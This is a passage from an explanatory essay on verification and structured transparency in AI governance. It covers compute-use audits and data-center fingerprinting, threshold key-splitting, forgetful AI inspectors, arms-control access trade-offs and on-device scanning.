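Inspectors could learn more by checking samples of what the computers did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that make a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, which don't reveal the data. Later they can choose some fingerprints and require the operator to supply the matching data to a sealed checking facility. If the operator has changed the data, the fingerprints won't match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes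 a related design in which computers from both sides would repeat the work and compare results.

If 1 percent of the jobs at a site broke the rules, checking 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one job in 10,000 broke them, inspectors would need to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Random checks therefore work much better against a large training run than against a few forbidden experiments.

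Two proposals from November 2026 would make companies account for all their computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would have to check both that the computers they can see are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using other computers.

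*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an AI company could report its use of computing power. The company logs every job, including who started it, when it ran and what kind of chip it used. Staff and AI software sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company adds up the hours, estimates how much hardware was idle, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor then checks them. In one example, work on more capable AI takes about two-thirds of a company's computing power before a slowdown and 20 percent during it.

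Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that auditors could use extra measures to limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a reported 20 percent could be as high as 26 percent. That is still far below two-thirds, so the report would be useful evidence of a slowdown.

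The same 6 percent error would be much too large for MIRI's draft treaty. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, it would amount to 60,000 chips, which could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 hours. The reports give the public a few percentages, but the auditors may need logs that identify users and sometimes contain their conversations with the AI.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace some of this access. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on proving that a particular model produced a particular answer, without the user having to trust the company. Proofs about training are harder. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, limits on training still depend on companies' own reports, and recent analyses conclude that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models.

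Logging and ordinary audits could begin now, but most of the other tools are still research. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better tools would allow them to reopen for permitted work. Checking that a site does only inference is probably easier than checking that its training stays within a limit. But in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying entirely on inference-only checks, because verifying training limits would allow some training to continue.

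### Splitting control among several keyholders

A secret key protects people only as long as nobody misuses it, so SecureDNA divides its key among several servers and requires a set number of them, such as three out of five, to work together. The method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented, uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder knows one point on the line, any two can find the key and one alone learns nothing about it. A parabola takes three points, so hiding the key on a parabola would require three keyholders. SecureDNA's servers never reassemble the key, and their shares change regularly, so with a three-of-five split a thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

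Suppose that each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to misuse the system and a 10 percent chance of refusing a legitimate request, and that they decide independently. The last column adds a 5 percent chance that a single regime gains control of all of them. (All these probabilities are invented.)

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance of blocking a legitimate request | Chance of misuse, including capture by one regime |
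|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Splitting control among several keyholders is very effective against individual bad actors. Requiring all of them to agree reduces misuse further, but one refusal can block the response to a real emergency. Once there are five keyholders, nearly all the remaining danger comes from the regime that controls them all, and adding more keyholders in the same country barely reduces it.

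Placing the keyholders in different countries would help. If three of five must agree to unlock the data and no country has more than two, taking over one country isn't enough. This protection would disappear under a world government, or if an alliance of countries turned authoritarian together. Keyholders can also give in without a change of regime. Unlocking data from Germany's Luca contact-tracing app required two keys, and police in Mainz got the data by persuading the health office to cooperate.

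Privacy can also make keyholders less useful as a safeguard. SecureDNA's key servers can limit how many sequences anyone tests, but they can't read the sequences, so they can't reject an improper one. Keyholders meant to prevent misuse need to see what they are approving.

### An inspector that forgets

Unlike a human, an AI might be able to inspect a weapons laboratory without remembering what was there. Both sides could agree on a model and a question, run the model on a sealed computer inside the laboratory, release only a yes or no, and erase everything else. The model could then examine things that governments would not show a foreign official, such as the code of an unreleased AI or the design of a vaccine.

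Proving that the computer has erased its data is difficult. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, provably wiping a rack of AI computers took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. Short answers can also reveal a lot when combined. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million, so the two sides would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

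Deleting the evidence makes mistakes harder to correct. If the inspector wrongly reports a violation, the laboratory can't point to the evidence that the inspector misread. A better arrangement would leave the evidence with the laboratory and give the other side only a fingerprint of it. The laboratory could then choose to show the evidence to an appeal panel, which could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it.

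If the inspector wrongly reports that there is no problem, nobody can go back and check. This matters because a DNA sequence that seemed harmless last year may turn out to be part of a weapon. Baum and colleagues suggest storing encrypted records of DNA orders and giving the old keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. That would help investigators find the source of the catastrophe, but it would also preserve a record that somebody else might want.

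### Access that reassures and exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring involves a trade-off. A state needs to see enough of its rival's weapons program to be confident that the rival isn't cheating, but the same access may reveal targets and weaknesses that would help it win a war. No agreement is possible if one side needs more access than the other can safely give. They find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, in competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

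Structured transparency can make an agreement possible by providing the same reassurance with less exposure. The warhead test, for example, could confirm that a warhead matches a reference warhead without revealing the design. Some exposure remains, because inspectors who choose the reference warhead at a missile base still visit the base. A meter on a data center also confirms where the data center is and when its computers are busy, which would be useful to anyone planning sabotage.

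Monitoring equipment can itself create distrust. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. But a government can't easily prove to a rival that a chip has no hidden function, and the rival may see a location-reporting feature as a spying device even if its purpose is to reassure another country.

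This is a strong argument for simple equipment outside the chip. In Kimpson and colleagues' design, the inspectors own the power meter and don't have to trust the chips. The data center's owner must still be confident that the meter records nothing except power use, but a meter is much easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors. The gel detectors in the warhead experiment had the same advantage.

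### Scanning people's own devices

The same methods can be used on ordinary people. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on iPhones against a coded list of known images of child sexual abuse before the owner uploaded them to Apple's cloud service. Apple would learn nothing about an account until that account had a certain number of matches. After strong opposition, the company dropped the plan in 2022.

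In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security experts argue that scanning on people's devices is dangerous even when the cryptography works. Police normally need a reason to search someone's private files, but this scanning would search everyone's in advance. Users couldn't see the list of material being searched for, and a government could order the company to add political material to it. Ronald Rivest, one of the experts, also helped design SecureDNA. His support for DNA screening is consistent with his objection to device scanning, because the screening covers only orders that a DNA company already receives, while a phone holds records of much of its owner's life.

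In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. For encrypted services, this would in practice have required scanning on users' devices. The European Parliament's 2023 position exempted end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member governments agreed on their own version, which dropped compulsory scanning but let companies scan voluntarily. Critics objected that this version's requirement to reduce risks could still push companies into scanning.

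A guardian could easily look for weapon recipes or forbidden AI research by scanning people's devices. The software would need little modification, because whoever controlled its list of search targets could change what it looked for.

### Who chooses the question?

Cryptography can limit who learns the results of an analysis, but it doesn't determine what the analysis looks for. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could analyze people's online activity with perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. The harm would come from the designers' intentions, even though the information flowed exactly as they planned.

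A yes-or-no answer is enough to persecute someone whose address is already known. Suppose the Netherlands had kept its population registers encrypted, and officials could ask only whether a given resident was Jewish. The system would have protected everyone's other details, but the German occupiers could still have learned what they most wanted to know.

Requiring several keyholders to approve any change to the question would help, as long as they can read the change. Apple planned a similar rule for its list of images, which would have included only those that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had listed. A delay before changes take effect would give people time to object. The operators could also publish a fingerprint of the list, so that everyone could see when it changed.

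These safeguards work best when the question is public, but a guardian may have good reasons to keep it secret. If the list includes a black ball that nobody else has discovered, publishing it could cause the catastrophe that the monitoring is meant to prevent. If the guardian keeps the entry secret, the public could see that the list had changed but not whether the new entry was a disease or a banned book. A few trusted people could read the entry, but everyone else would have to trust them, just as they would have to trust the guardian.

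Narrow sensors provide a more reliable limit. A new government can't use a site's power meter to read people's letters, or a DNA screener to search for political opinions. But a phone scanner or an AI inspector can extract almost any information from what it observes, so its limits depend mainly on whoever gives it instructions. A guardian that wanted to remain safe even under a tyrant's control would therefore use equipment that physically can't do much beyond its intended task, even if more flexible equipment would catch more.

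Deleting data protects only the past. If a guardian has cameras in every home, a regime that captures it can start recording that evening.
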